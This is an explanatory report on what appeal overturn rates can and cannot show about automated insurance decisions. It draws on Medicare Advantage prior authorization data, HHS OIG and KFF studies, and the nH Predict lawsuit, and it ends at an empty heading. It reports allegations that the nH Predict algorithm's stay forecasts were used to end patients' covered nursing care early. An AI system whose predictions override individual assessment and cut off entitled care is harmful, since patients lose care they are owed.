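# Appeal overturn rates as a measure of the quality of automated decisions

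## What is an appeal overturn rate?

An appeal overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a second review reverses, wholly or in part. Insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms now use software to help make very large numbers of decisions. Outsiders can seldom inspect the software, but they can sometimes find out how appeals ended. If an insurer reverses eight in ten of the refusals that patients appeal, that figure is of some use in judging its decisions, but it does not mean that eight in ten of all its refusals were wrong.

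Much of the best-documented evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide US Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. The government pays a plan a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health, and the plan must cover all medically necessary care within Medicare's benefits package. A plan may therefore profit from denying care it is required to cover. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) described this concern in *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018).

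### One request from start to finish

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is in hospital after a stroke, and her doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. Her health plan requires prior authorization, meaning that it must agree to cover the stay before it begins, so the hospital submits a request online or by fax. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, 99% of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for some services, usually the expensive ones.

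Software can affect the decision at more than one point. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives two examples, drawing on documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization". A doctor or nurse still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable, but in testing the tool cut the average review by six to ten minutes. The second example comes from naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealthcare's parent company. In a sample case from a 2022 presentation, a naviHealth coordinator ran an algorithm called nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to work out where she should recover.

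The federal regulation on plan decisions, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a physician or another health professional with the right expertise to review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, allows software to assist. But CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) makes the plan responsible for what the software does, and rules out an algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, notes and doctor's recommendations. Software and staff therefore usually produce an "automated" denial in this field together. A mistake may come from the software, from the reviewer, or from a reviewer deferring too readily to the software, a risk the Senate staff raised.

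Suppose the plan refuses the nursing stay. It must send the patient a letter that explains the refusal and how to appeal. She then has 65 days from the date of the notice to appeal, according to CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*, and her treating doctor may file on her behalf under the appeals regulation published on FindLaw. If neither appeals, she goes without the stay or pays for it herself. A partial refusal also counts as a denial, as in KFF's example of a plan that approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

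If she appeals, the plan reviews the original evidence and anything new that she or her doctor sends. It then overturns all or part of the denial, or upholds it.

### The levels of appeal in Medicare Advantage

An upheld denial can be appealed to the next level. The table lists the levels in order, with the minimum amounts for 2026 from CMS's chart *Medicare Managed Care (Part C – Medicare Advantage)*.

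| Level | Who decides | How a case gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan itself, for most appeals | The patient, her doctor or another eligible provider files |
| 2 | The independent review entity, an outside contractor | Automatically, if the plan upholds any part of its denial |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | A party asks, with at least $200 in dispute |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | A party asks |
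| Court | A federal district court | A party sues, with at least $1,960 in dispute |

When a hospital is about to discharge a patient, or a provider is about to end certain services such as home health care, the first-level appeal goes to a body called a Quality Improvement Organization instead of the plan.

Appeals move automatically from the plan to the independent review entity, which is unusual and useful. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a plan that upholds its denial "in whole or in part" must send the entity the case file and its decision. C2C Innovative Solutions has held the contract for these reviews since May 1, 2026, when it replaced Maximus. The entity has 72 hours to decide an urgent case and normally 30 days for other requests for care not yet given. It employs its own doctors and other health professionals, according to HHS's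 *Level 2 Appeals*. They consider Medicare's rules, the patient's agreement with the plan, the case file and any further information the patient provides, according to C2C's *Medicare Appeals and Your Rights*.

So a patient who loses at the plan does not have to appeal again to reach the outside reviewer, and the plan cannot count on her giving up at that point. From the third level on, someone has to request the appeal. Payment disputes between a plan and its in-network providers generally stay with the plan and do not go to the outside reviewer. If the plan dismisses an appeal, for instance because it was late, the patient must request a review of the dismissal herself.

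Automatic forwarding also affects which cases the independent review entity receives, because the plan has already conceded the denials it was willing to concede in full. The second-level overturn rate is therefore based on the remaining cases and is not directly comparable with the first-level rate. A reversal is also not always final, since plans may appeal at the third and fourth levels.

### Four counts and the rates built from them

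Let D be the number of denials in a group, A the number that people appeal, and R the number of appealed denials that the reviewer reverses in full or in part. Let W be the number of denials, appealed or not, that broke the rule the system is meant to apply. KFF's national figures for 2024, scaled down to 1,000 denials, can serve as an example.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | D | 1,000 |
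| Appealed denials | A | 115 |
| Reversals | R | 93 |
| Wrongful denials | W | unknown |
| Appeal rate | A/D | 11.5% |
| Overturn rate | R/A | about 81% |
| Reversed share of denials | R/D | 9.3% |
| Wrongful denial rate | W/D | unknown |

The reversed share of denials is the appeal rate times the overturn rate:

R/D = (A/D) × (R/A) = 0.115 × 0.809 ≈ 0.093

The 93 overturned denials are 81% of the denials that were appealed and 9.3% of all denials. A critic of the plan will prefer the larger figure and the plan the smaller, but calling either one an error rate is misleading because it requires an assumption that the records don't support. Using 81% means assuming that the 885 denials nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones were reversed, and using 9.3% means assuming that all 885 were correct.

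R and A also depend on how appeals are counted. KFF counts only the reversals that plans make themselves. If the independent review entity reversed two of the 22 denials that the plan upheld in the example, counting them would raise R to 95 and the overturn rate to 82.6%. HHS OIG left dismissed appeals out of its calculations for 2014–16 because CMS did not require plans to report them in 2014 and 2015. Plans report the appeals they decided in a year alongside the denials they issued in that year, so some appeals decided in early January concern denials from the previous year. These choices don't change a national figure much, but they could matter for a small plan with a few dozen appeals.

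### Misalignment and three yardsticks

W counts denials that broke "the rule", but there may be more than one candidate for that rule. The the same problem affects the word "misalignment", which in this report means a systematic gap between a system's decisions and the rule or purpose it was deployed to serve. Writing on AI safety often uses the word to suggest a model with aims of its own, but the meaning here is broader. "System" covers the software, the staff and the procedures that connect them. A tendency to refuse nursing stays to patients who qualify for them is misalignment, whether or not anybody intended it, while a single careless denial is only an error.

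One standard for judging a decision is the operator's own policy, which in Medicare Advantage includes the plan's internal coverage criteria and billing rules. A denial is wrong by this standard if the software or the reviewer misapplied the policy.

Another is the governing law or contract. Under the CMS guidance, a plan must follow Medicare's coverage criteria where these are fully established. It may add its own criteria only where they are not, and those criteria must be based on published evidence and made public. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care. A plan whose policy was to stop paying on the predicted day could follow that policy exactly and still break Medicare's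 rules whenever a patient needed care for longer than predicted.

The last standard is how well a decision serves the interests behind the rule, above all the patient's health. Regulators try to write this into the law. A plan that adds a criterion to fill out Medicare's general provisions must show that the criterion's clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh its harms, including those from delayed or reduced access to care. Still, a decision can satisfy the law and leave a patient worse off, because general coverage rules can't account for every difference between patients.

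Investigators have found denials that fail by the first two measures. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports, from a review of case files, that plans refused some care requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Plans also refused some payments that met both Medicare's rules and the plans' own billing rules, which violated their own policy as well as the law.

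For Medicare Advantage, it is natural to interpret W according to the law, since the government pays the plan to provide Medicare's benefits. Appeals do not always apply that standard correctly. The plan itself reviews first-level appeals, and if it has misread Medicare's rules, it may misread them again. The independent review entity must determine whether the plan complied with Medicare's requirements, so its decisions come closer to the legal standard, but it reviews far fewer cases.

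### Wrongful approvals

A system can also break its rules by approving requests it should deny, and appeals of denials don't detect those errors. The Code of Federal Regulations grants a right to appeal an "adverse" decision, so a patient approved for a service that Medicare's rules exclude has nothing to appeal and no reason to complain.

Overturn rates don't count wrongful approvals. Plans denied 7.7% of prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF, so there were about 12,000 full approvals for every 1,000 denials. If two plans had the record in the table above, but one wrongly approved 100 requests and the other 3,000, their appeal rates and overturn rates would be identical. A plan that approved every request would have no overturn rate, even if some of those approvals broke the rules.

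Operators have their own reasons to look for such errors, but they have to find them without relying on appeals. CVS, one of the three insurers in the Senate inquiry, tested a predictive model for inpatient admissions and found that a version built to "Maximize Approvals" approved too many cases that the company thought it should deny. Later documents called these "Mistake" approvals and put their rate ten times higher for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) than for acute hospital admissions. The label reflects the company's own standard, so it doesn't show how many of these patients qualified under Medicare's rules.

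### Two gaps between the overturn rate and the wrongful denial rate

Even for denials alone, the overturn rate can differ greatly from W/D, partly because of selection, which is how some denials lead to appeals and others do not. The 115 appealed denials may be quite unlike the other 885. Suppose that all 93 reversals corrected wrongful denials and that the 22 upheld denials were right. If 20 of the 885 unappealed denials were also wrongful, W is 113 and the wrongful denial rate is 11.3%. If 600 of them were wrongful, because many patients were too ill to appeal or did not understand the letter, W is 693 and the rate is 69.3%. The plan reports an overturn rate of 81% in either case.

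The rest of the gap arises because a reversal does not always correct an error. HHS OIG gives the example of a plan that covers out-of-network care only with a referral from an in-network doctor. The plan denies a request that lacks proof of the referral, then pays when the patient's appeal includes it. This reversal counts toward R, although the plan may have decided correctly on the evidence it had. The false-reversal share, ε, is the proportion of reversals like this one. If ε were 0.2, about 19 of the 93 reversals would be of this kind and 74 would correct a real error. Some of the 22 upheld denials may also have been wrongful, but they do not count toward R.

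In its 2026 review of admissions to skilled nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the inspector general's office concluded from a very high overturn rate that plans had at first refused medically necessary care to some members. That conclusion is modest, and it holds unless practically every reversal was due to missing paperwork. The office also raised concern about the denials that nobody had appealed. This concern is a reasonable ground for investigation, but estimating how many of those denials were wrong would require knowing how similar they are to the appealed ones.

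## What do health insurers' appeal records show?

Medicare Advantage plans must send CMS yearly counts of their prior authorization decisions, appeals and appeal outcomes. KFF analysed these counts for 2019 to 2024. In 2024 the plans decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Nearly three-quarters of these were full denials. Patients and providers appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The plans reversed about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7%), at least in part.

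People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023, and the overturn rate stayed above 80% in each year of this period. As a result, the share of all denials that were reversed rose by roughly half, from a little over 6% in 2019 to 9.3% in 2024. Anyone who followed only the overturn rate would have missed this rise. The plans' first decisions did not necessarily get worse, since the same rise would occur if the plans denied the same kinds of requests as before and more people appealed.

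### The 2014–16 baseline

HHS OIG's 2018 report, the usual point of comparison, covers 101 million denials from 2014 to 2016. Patients and providers appealed 1.1% of them. Plans reversed the denial in 75% of the appeals they decided, about 216,000 a year, and the rate changed little over the three years. An earlier OIG study found that plans reversed more than half of appealed prior authorization denials in late 2007.

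The older appeal rate, 1.1%, covers both prior authorization requests and claims for payment, which providers file after they have given the care. Payment claims made up about 94% of all requests in those years and 82% of the reversals. The rise from 1.1% to 11.5% therefore doesn't show that people became ten times as likely to appeal.

The report's numbers give a rough appeal rate for prior authorization alone. The remaining 18% of reversals is about 39,000 a year, and plans denied about 1 million prior authorization requests in 2016. If 2016 was a typical year, plans reversed about 4% of those denials on appeal, so people appealed at least 4% of them. That is several times the published 1.1%, so the appeal rate for care not yet given has grown much less than tenfold since then.

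The inspector general's office also calculated rates for individual contracts between CMS and the insurers, each of which usually covers several plans. Among the 320 contracts with at least 50 appeals in 2016, the median overturn rate was 77%, but rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and 76 contracts were above 90%. Appeal rates ranged from 0 to 40.5%, and 18 contracts had rates below 0.1%. Those 18 issued 2.4 million denials and received 1,838 appeals, or one for every 1,300 denials, so their overturn rates are almost no guide to the quality of most of their decisions. The office recommended that CMS look more closely at contracts with extremely high overturn rates or extremely low appeal rates. That seems right, although the office did not review medical records and could not say which of these contracts had wrongly denied care.

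Outside reviewers reversed a much smaller share of the cases that reached them. The independent review entity reversed 10%, and administrative law judges reversed 27%. The 10% rate is weak evidence that the plans' denials were sound, because the plans had already reversed three out of four appealed denials themselves.

### Differences between insurers

Appeal and reversal rates varied widely among insurers in 2024. Members and providers appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS and 1.6% at Kaiser. Centene reversed the highest share of appealed denials, 95.5%, and Kaiser reversed the lowest, 51.0%. Out of every 1,000 Kaiser denials, about 16 led to an appeal and 8 to a reversal, compared with 115 and 93 nationally.

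Kaiser is unusual because, as KFF points out, it generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and reviewers may settle many disagreements before anyone files a formal request. The counts are consistent with that explanation for its low appeal rate, but also with members not knowing how to appeal.

The denial rate depends on how many requests an insurer asks doctors to submit. The last column below shows denials per member, which is KFF's figure for requests per member multiplied by the share denied.

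| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but members of the two companies had requests denied about equally often. Some insurers exempt doctors with a good record from prior authorization, a practice called gold carding. This removes many requests that the insurer would have approved, which raises the denial rate on the rest.

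Centene stands out for having many denials per member and reversing nearly every denial that is appealed. A regulator with time to examine only one of these four companies could reasonably choose Centene. Still, an overturn rate near 100% could come from careless first decisions or from a policy of conceding almost any appeal, perhaps to avoid sending the file to the independent review entity.

### Traditional Medicare

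Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly rather than through private plans, requires prior authorization for only a few services. In fiscal year 2022, it denied 72,029 requests, or 27.6% of those it reviewed. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of the denials, and 28.7% of the appeals succeeded.

The government may make better first decisions than private plans, but the gap between 28.7% and 80.7% can't establish this, because the two programs review different services. CMS chose several of the services it reviews because people had often used them unnecessarily, or because the procedures were likely to be cosmetic. In KFF's figures for 2022, the overturn rate also varies a great deal from one of these services to another.

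| Service | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 52 |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 15 |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 10 |

Of the three services, medical equipment had by far the highest overturn rate but the fewest reversals per denial, so it would rank first as the likely trouble spot on one measure and last on the other. The combined overturn rate of 28.7% is low mainly because few of the appeals concerned equipment. A larger share of equipment appeals would have raised it, even if reviewers had treated every kind of case exactly as before.

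### The first public figures for 2025

In March 2026, insurers in several federal programs had to post prior authorization figures on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles these figures for the largest companies. On average, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid managed care, in which private plans cover people with low incomes. The average was 43% in the federal Marketplace, where individuals buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

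The Medicare Advantage appeal overturn rates of 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 measure different things, so they don't establish that the rate fell. The 2024 figure comes from counts that insurers across the whole program sent to CMS. The 2025 figure covers six large insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members, and it leaves out urgent requests because insurers could choose whether to publish appeal results for those.

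The change in weighting probably matters too. For 2024, KFF divided total reversals by total appeals. For 2025, most insurers supplied only percentages, so KFF averaged them, weighting each contract by its number of members. Suppose two contracts have equal membership, but members of one file 1,000 appeals and win 90%, while members of the other file 50 and win 40%. Pooling the cases gives an overturn rate of 88% (920 of 1,050), while weighting by membership gives 65%. Kaiser has a large membership that rarely appealed in 2024, and it overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, so weighting by membership may well have lowered the overall rate. Nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much without the missing counts.

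In its guidance, CMS tells insurers to combine internal and external reviews, but it seems to have added that instruction only in early 2026, shortly before the deadline. The 2024 figure counts only the plans' own reversals. There may have been some real decline between the two years, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

Reported denial rates have similar problems. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026), a first look at the new postings from April, cites a 95% approval rate for Medicare Advantage from UnitedHealthcare's website. In the August analysis, the company denied 17% of standard requests in that program. KFF does not reconcile the two figures. The weighting and the separation of standard from urgent requests may explain part of the gap, but readers would view the company very differently depending on which figure they saw.

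The comparison between programs is more reliable, since KFF treated all three in much the same way. HHS OIG has suggested one explanation for the higher rate in Medicare Advantage: plans there review first appeals more carefully because an outside reviewer will automatically see any denial they uphold. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no such automatic review. Centene's results fit this explanation, since it overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the Marketplace. UnitedHealth's results fit less well, since it overturned 81% in Medicaid, while the other insurers with usable figures ranged from 22% to 48%. Automatic review may raise the overturn rate, but an insurer can evidently have a high rate without it. The programs also serve different patients, who need different services.

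### Claims for care already given

Marketplace insurers report separately on payment claims, and patients appeal these denials even less often. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers using the federal HealthCare.gov site denied about 85 million claims from in-network providers, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and overturned the rest. At least 5,881 cases went on to an external reviewer, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. The appeal and external review counts are minimums because CMS withholds any count below 10, which also prevented KFF from calculating the outcomes of the external reviews.

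Most of these denials have little to do with whether a patient needed care. Lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims. Administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, made up 25%, and "other" made up 36%. A provider who left out a code can often correct the claim and resubmit it without appealing. If the insurer then pays, the claim no longer counts as a denial, so the records of both denials and appeals leave out many errors that were fixed this way.

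*Variation in medical claim denials*, an analysis of claims from the Inovalon dataset, reports an "overturn rate" of 60.8% for professional services in Medicare Advantage. This is a share of all initial denials, whether or not anyone appealed, because insurers at first denied 10.5% of the claims and in the end denied 4.1%, and 10.5% × (1 − 0.608) ≈ 4.1%. Formal appeals could hardly produce a rate that high if people appeal about one payment denial in a hundred, as they did in 2014–16. Most of the corrections must therefore happen outside formal appeals, so appeal records miss them. Since an "overturn rate" can be a share of all denials or only of appealed ones, the denominator needs checking wherever the term appears.

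### External reviews in three states

States regulate many private health plans and often give patients a further appeal to independent doctors. California, which publishes unusually full results, resolved 3,477 of these independent medical reviews in 2024, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report*. The reviewers overturned the plan's denial in 51% of them and upheld it in 27%. In the remaining 22%, the plan reversed its denial after the patient applied to the state.

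The department accurately reports that 73% of patients received the service they had asked for, a figure that includes cases in which the plan reversed its own decision. Excluding those cases, independent doctors disagreed with the plan 65% of the time (51 out of 78). In the same year, the state closed another 1,727 applications without resolving them, because the patient had not yet complained to the plan, did not reply, withdrew or was ineligible. If those applications are counted as well, about 49% of applicants got the service through the review.

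Few Californians take a dispute as far as a review. Blue Shield of California had 5.6 resolved reviews per 10,000 members, and Kaiser had 0.36. At the large plans, reviewers upheld 47% of denials of treatments as experimental, but only 25% of denials of treatments as medically unnecessary.

Maryland's figures follow denials from the insurer's first decision to the state regulator and cover only disputes over medical necessity. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025) counts 111,426 denials by the insurers it regulates. Patients and providers appealed 11,526 of them, and the insurers fully reversed 49.9% of those and modified another 3.6%. The state then investigated 395 complaints from people who were still dissatisfied, and 66.8% of those complaints ended with the denial reversed or modified. For every 1,000 denials, insurers changed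 about 55 on appeal, and the state's investigations led to changes in another two or three.

ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* summarises a study of 51,394 external appeals in New York that closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that reviewers had overturned 46.7% of the denials, in whole or in part. According to Healthcare Dive, the share rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, and ranged from about 36% to 85% across insurers. The researchers suggest that the rise may reflect failing oversight earlier in the process. That is plausible, but they lacked data on all the state's denials. Insurers might have been wrongly denying more care, conceding fewer appeals internally, or facing better-prepared patients. Bruch also acknowledged that reviewers may receive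 information the insurer never had.

In all three states, outside reviewers overturned a much larger share of cases than Medicare's independent review entity did in 2014–16. A good part of the difference could arise because state reviewers see only cases that patients kept appealing, while Medicare's entity also sees cases that patients would have dropped.

The table compares the main first-level appeal records. In the 2014–16 row, the overturn rate covers only appeals to the plans themselves, but the appeal rate and reversed share also include appeals to Quality Improvement Organizations, which reversed 26% of the decisions appealed to them.

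| Records | Denials | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversed share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, care and payment, 2014–16 | 101 million | 1.1% | 75% | 0.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 29% | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov, in-network claims, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
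| Maryland, medical necessity, 2024 | 111,426 | 10.3% | 54% | 5.5% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows have similar overturn rates, but the reversed share is about 13 times as large in one as in the other. Nearly all of that difference comes from how often people appealed, and much of it from the kind of request.

### Defects in the data

Insurers are allowed to publish percentages without counts, which is the most basic defect in the new public figures. A company that reports 0% of denials overturned may have rejected every appeal or received none, and KFF notes that it isn't required to say which. An overturn rate of 80% could mean four reversals in five appeals or 40,000 in 50,000. With only five appeals, one different outcome would change the rate by 20 percentage points.

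None of the federal figures for Medicare Advantage is broken down by service, although CMS has begun a pilot to collect such data. The traditional Medicare figures show how much a breakdown can matter. A plan's overturn rate may fall because its decisions improved or because its members appealed fewer denials of the kind that it usually reverses. Federal investigators had to request their own data to examine denials of nursing and rehabilitation care. The new postings also omit prescription drugs, which made up 57% of the denials in Maryland, and they give no reasons for denials or reversals.

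Partial reversals count the same as full ones in the overturn rate. If a patient approved for 10 of 14 therapy sessions appeals for the other four and wins one, the appeal counts as successful, though she is still three sessions short. The split between full and partial reversals may not be reliable. HHS OIG reports 18,858 partial reversals in 2015 and 2,594 in 2016, while full reversals rose from about 192,000 to 228,000 and the combined overturn rate stayed at 75%. The 86% drop in partial reversals looks more like a change in how plans classified their decisions than a change in what patients received, though OIG offers no explanation.

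KFF's 2024 analysis does not include requests that someone withdrew or a plan dismissed. If a doctor gives up on a request after a discouraging phone call with the insurer, the patient may go without the care just as she would after a denial, but her case is not counted in D and she has no denial to appeal. The records don't show how often this happens.

Some of the counts are also hard to believe. In Maryland's tables for 2024, Aetna Health has 178 denials and 246 appeals, an appeal rate of 138%. It has 18 appeals about emergency room care but no emergency room denials. A few appeals will concern denials from the year before, but that seems unlikely to account for so many, and the company may have used different definitions on the two forms. The error is easy to spot because the rate is above 100%, but a similar mismatch that produced a rate of 20% would be hard to notice.

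## What do the records show about decisions made with algorithms?

The counts insurers send to the government don't record whether software was used in a decision. The nearest substitute is data on requests for care after a hospital stay, a large share of which are handled by one contractor with a well-known algorithm. In June 2026 the inspector general's office published two studies of these requests, using records from 19 insurers for June 2024. One is the review of skilled nursing facilities. The other, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two costlier settings. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, for more than 25 days on average, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke. The 19 insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86%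 of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in post-acute and long-term care.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the main rates from both studies. The last two columns below are products of those rates.

| Setting, June 2024 | Share denied | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversed share of denials | Reversals per 1,000 requests |
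|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 84 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 72 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 21 |

The 95% overturn rate for nursing facilities drew the most attention, but insurers denied far fewer of those requests, and people appealed a smaller share of the denials. Per 1,000 requests, insurers reversed about four times as many denials for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities. The share of all denials that insurers reversed also varied much less across the three settings than the overturn rate did.

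These rates are all well above the Medicare Advantage averages of 7.7% for denials and 11.5% for appeals, except for the overturn rates in the two costlier settings, which are about half the national figure. A national average can therefore hide both kinds of problem. Even a reversed denial can harm patients, since an initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average, often while the patient waited in hospital.

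Insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, and their overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. The three largest insurers denied requests for the two costlier settings, inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, at higher rates than most of their peers. CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, according to MedCity News' *OIG* (2026).

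### The contractor naviHealth

Insurers handled some of these requests themselves and passed others to contractors. The largest contractor, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, processed half of the nursing facility requests in the study. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it processed, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work in-house and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed.

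Appeals of nursing facility denials nearly always succeeded, whether or not naviHealth had issued the denial. With half the requests and a 14% denial rate, naviHealth issued 7 of every 12 denials, or 58%. If people appealed its denials as often as other denials, its 97% overturn rate and the overall rate of 95% imply a rate of about 92% for the others (0.58 × 97% + 0.42 × 92% ≈ 95%). The published percentages are rounded, and the appeal rates may have differed, but naviHealth would have had to account for more than four-fifths of the appeals before the rate for other denials fell below 85%.

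The contractor stands out more for its denial rates in the other two settings. It denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, higher rates than those of in-house reviewers or other contractors, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. In response, the inspector general's office questioned whether insurers train and oversee their contractors properly.

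### What nH Predict takes in and puts out

naviHealth is best known for its algorithm nH Predict. UnitedHealth began using the tool in July 2019 and bought naviHealth the following year. The most detailed public description comes from people suing the company, who rely on reporting by the health news site STAT. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two former members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, list the inputs as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The tool compares these with the records of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how much care the patient will need, how long the stay should last and on what date she should leave.

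A forecast can lead to a denial if staff treat its target date as the day coverage should end, and the plaintiffs allege that naviHealth pushed staff to do this. They say the company set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the projected days and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. For a single 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Even as an average, it would give a coordinator a reason to end one stay early after another had run long.

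The natural way to measure such a tool's accuracy is to compare the predicted stay with the stay each patient turned out to need. Appeals provide little of this information. Suppose nH Predict produces forecasts for 1,000 patients and 300 are too short. Reviewers catch 250 of these and extend the stay, but coverage ends too early for the other 50 patients. Ten patients appeal and nine win. The overturn rate is 90%, although 30% of the forecasts were too short and 5% of patients lost coverage they were entitled to. If 600 forecasts had been too short and reviewers had caught 550, the appeals could have had the same results. Forecasts that were too long would not appear in the appeals at all.

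### The "90% error rate" in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the first paragraph of the Lokken complaint, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The complaint gives the basis for this figure much later, where the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of "patient claim denials" are reversed, either through the company's internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They treat this as proof that the tool is inaccurate. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it to be true but can't yet prove it from direct knowledge.

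The 90% in the allegation has to be an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, even though the allegation's literal wording covers all denials. In the second paragraph of the complaint, the plaintiffs say that roughly 0.2% of people appeal, so at most about two denials in 1,000 could be reversed on appeal. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, interprets the figure the same way, although he is a prominent critic of the insurance industry and sympathetic to the suit.

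The 0.2% has a problem of its own. The plaintiffs' footnote cites a KFF analysis of Marketplace plans in 2021, which serve a mostly younger population and have different appeal rules. For nursing facility admissions in Medicare Advantage, the inspector general's office found an appeal rate of 18%, or 90 times as high. The two pairs of figures describe very different situations:

| Figures used | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
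|---|---|---|---|
| The Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | about 2 |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | about 171 |

The lower appeal rate, 0.2%, is more alarming because it means almost nobody gets a mistake corrected. It is also much weaker evidence about the tool, since the plaintiffs would be judging it by two denials in every thousand. A rate nearer 18% would help their statistical argument, though it would undercut their claim that hardly anyone appeals. The same 0.2% appears in a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood filed a month later against Humana, which used the same tool.

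In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), a larger group of Lokken plaintiffs kept both figures and added that more than 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal. That is about the rate KFF found for all Medicare Advantage insurers and all services. The figure can hardly show that nH Predict is unusually bad, because it includes decisions on scans, surgery and many other services that don't involve the tool.

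The plaintiffs' 90% figure is also limited to internal appeals and appeals to administrative law judges. Many of their complaints are about stays that the company cut short, and appeals of those decisions go first to a Quality Improvement Organization. In 2014–16 these organizations reversed 26% of the Medicare Advantage decisions that reached them. That rate predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict and includes hospital discharges, so it doesn't refute the 90%, but it is a reason to doubt that people appealing the end of a stay win as often as people appealing a refused admission.

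An overturn rate can be a poor measure of what the plaintiffs want to prove. Lokken's case is the lawsuit's lead example of a wrongful denial, but it lowers the overturn rate because his appeal failed. He was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for his nursing facility care from July 1 to about July 20, then stopped, saying that more days there were not medically necessary. His family appealed, and the company turned them down, pointing out that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. His physical therapist had recorded weakness and reduced mobility. According to Potter, the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

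### The company's reply and the state of the case

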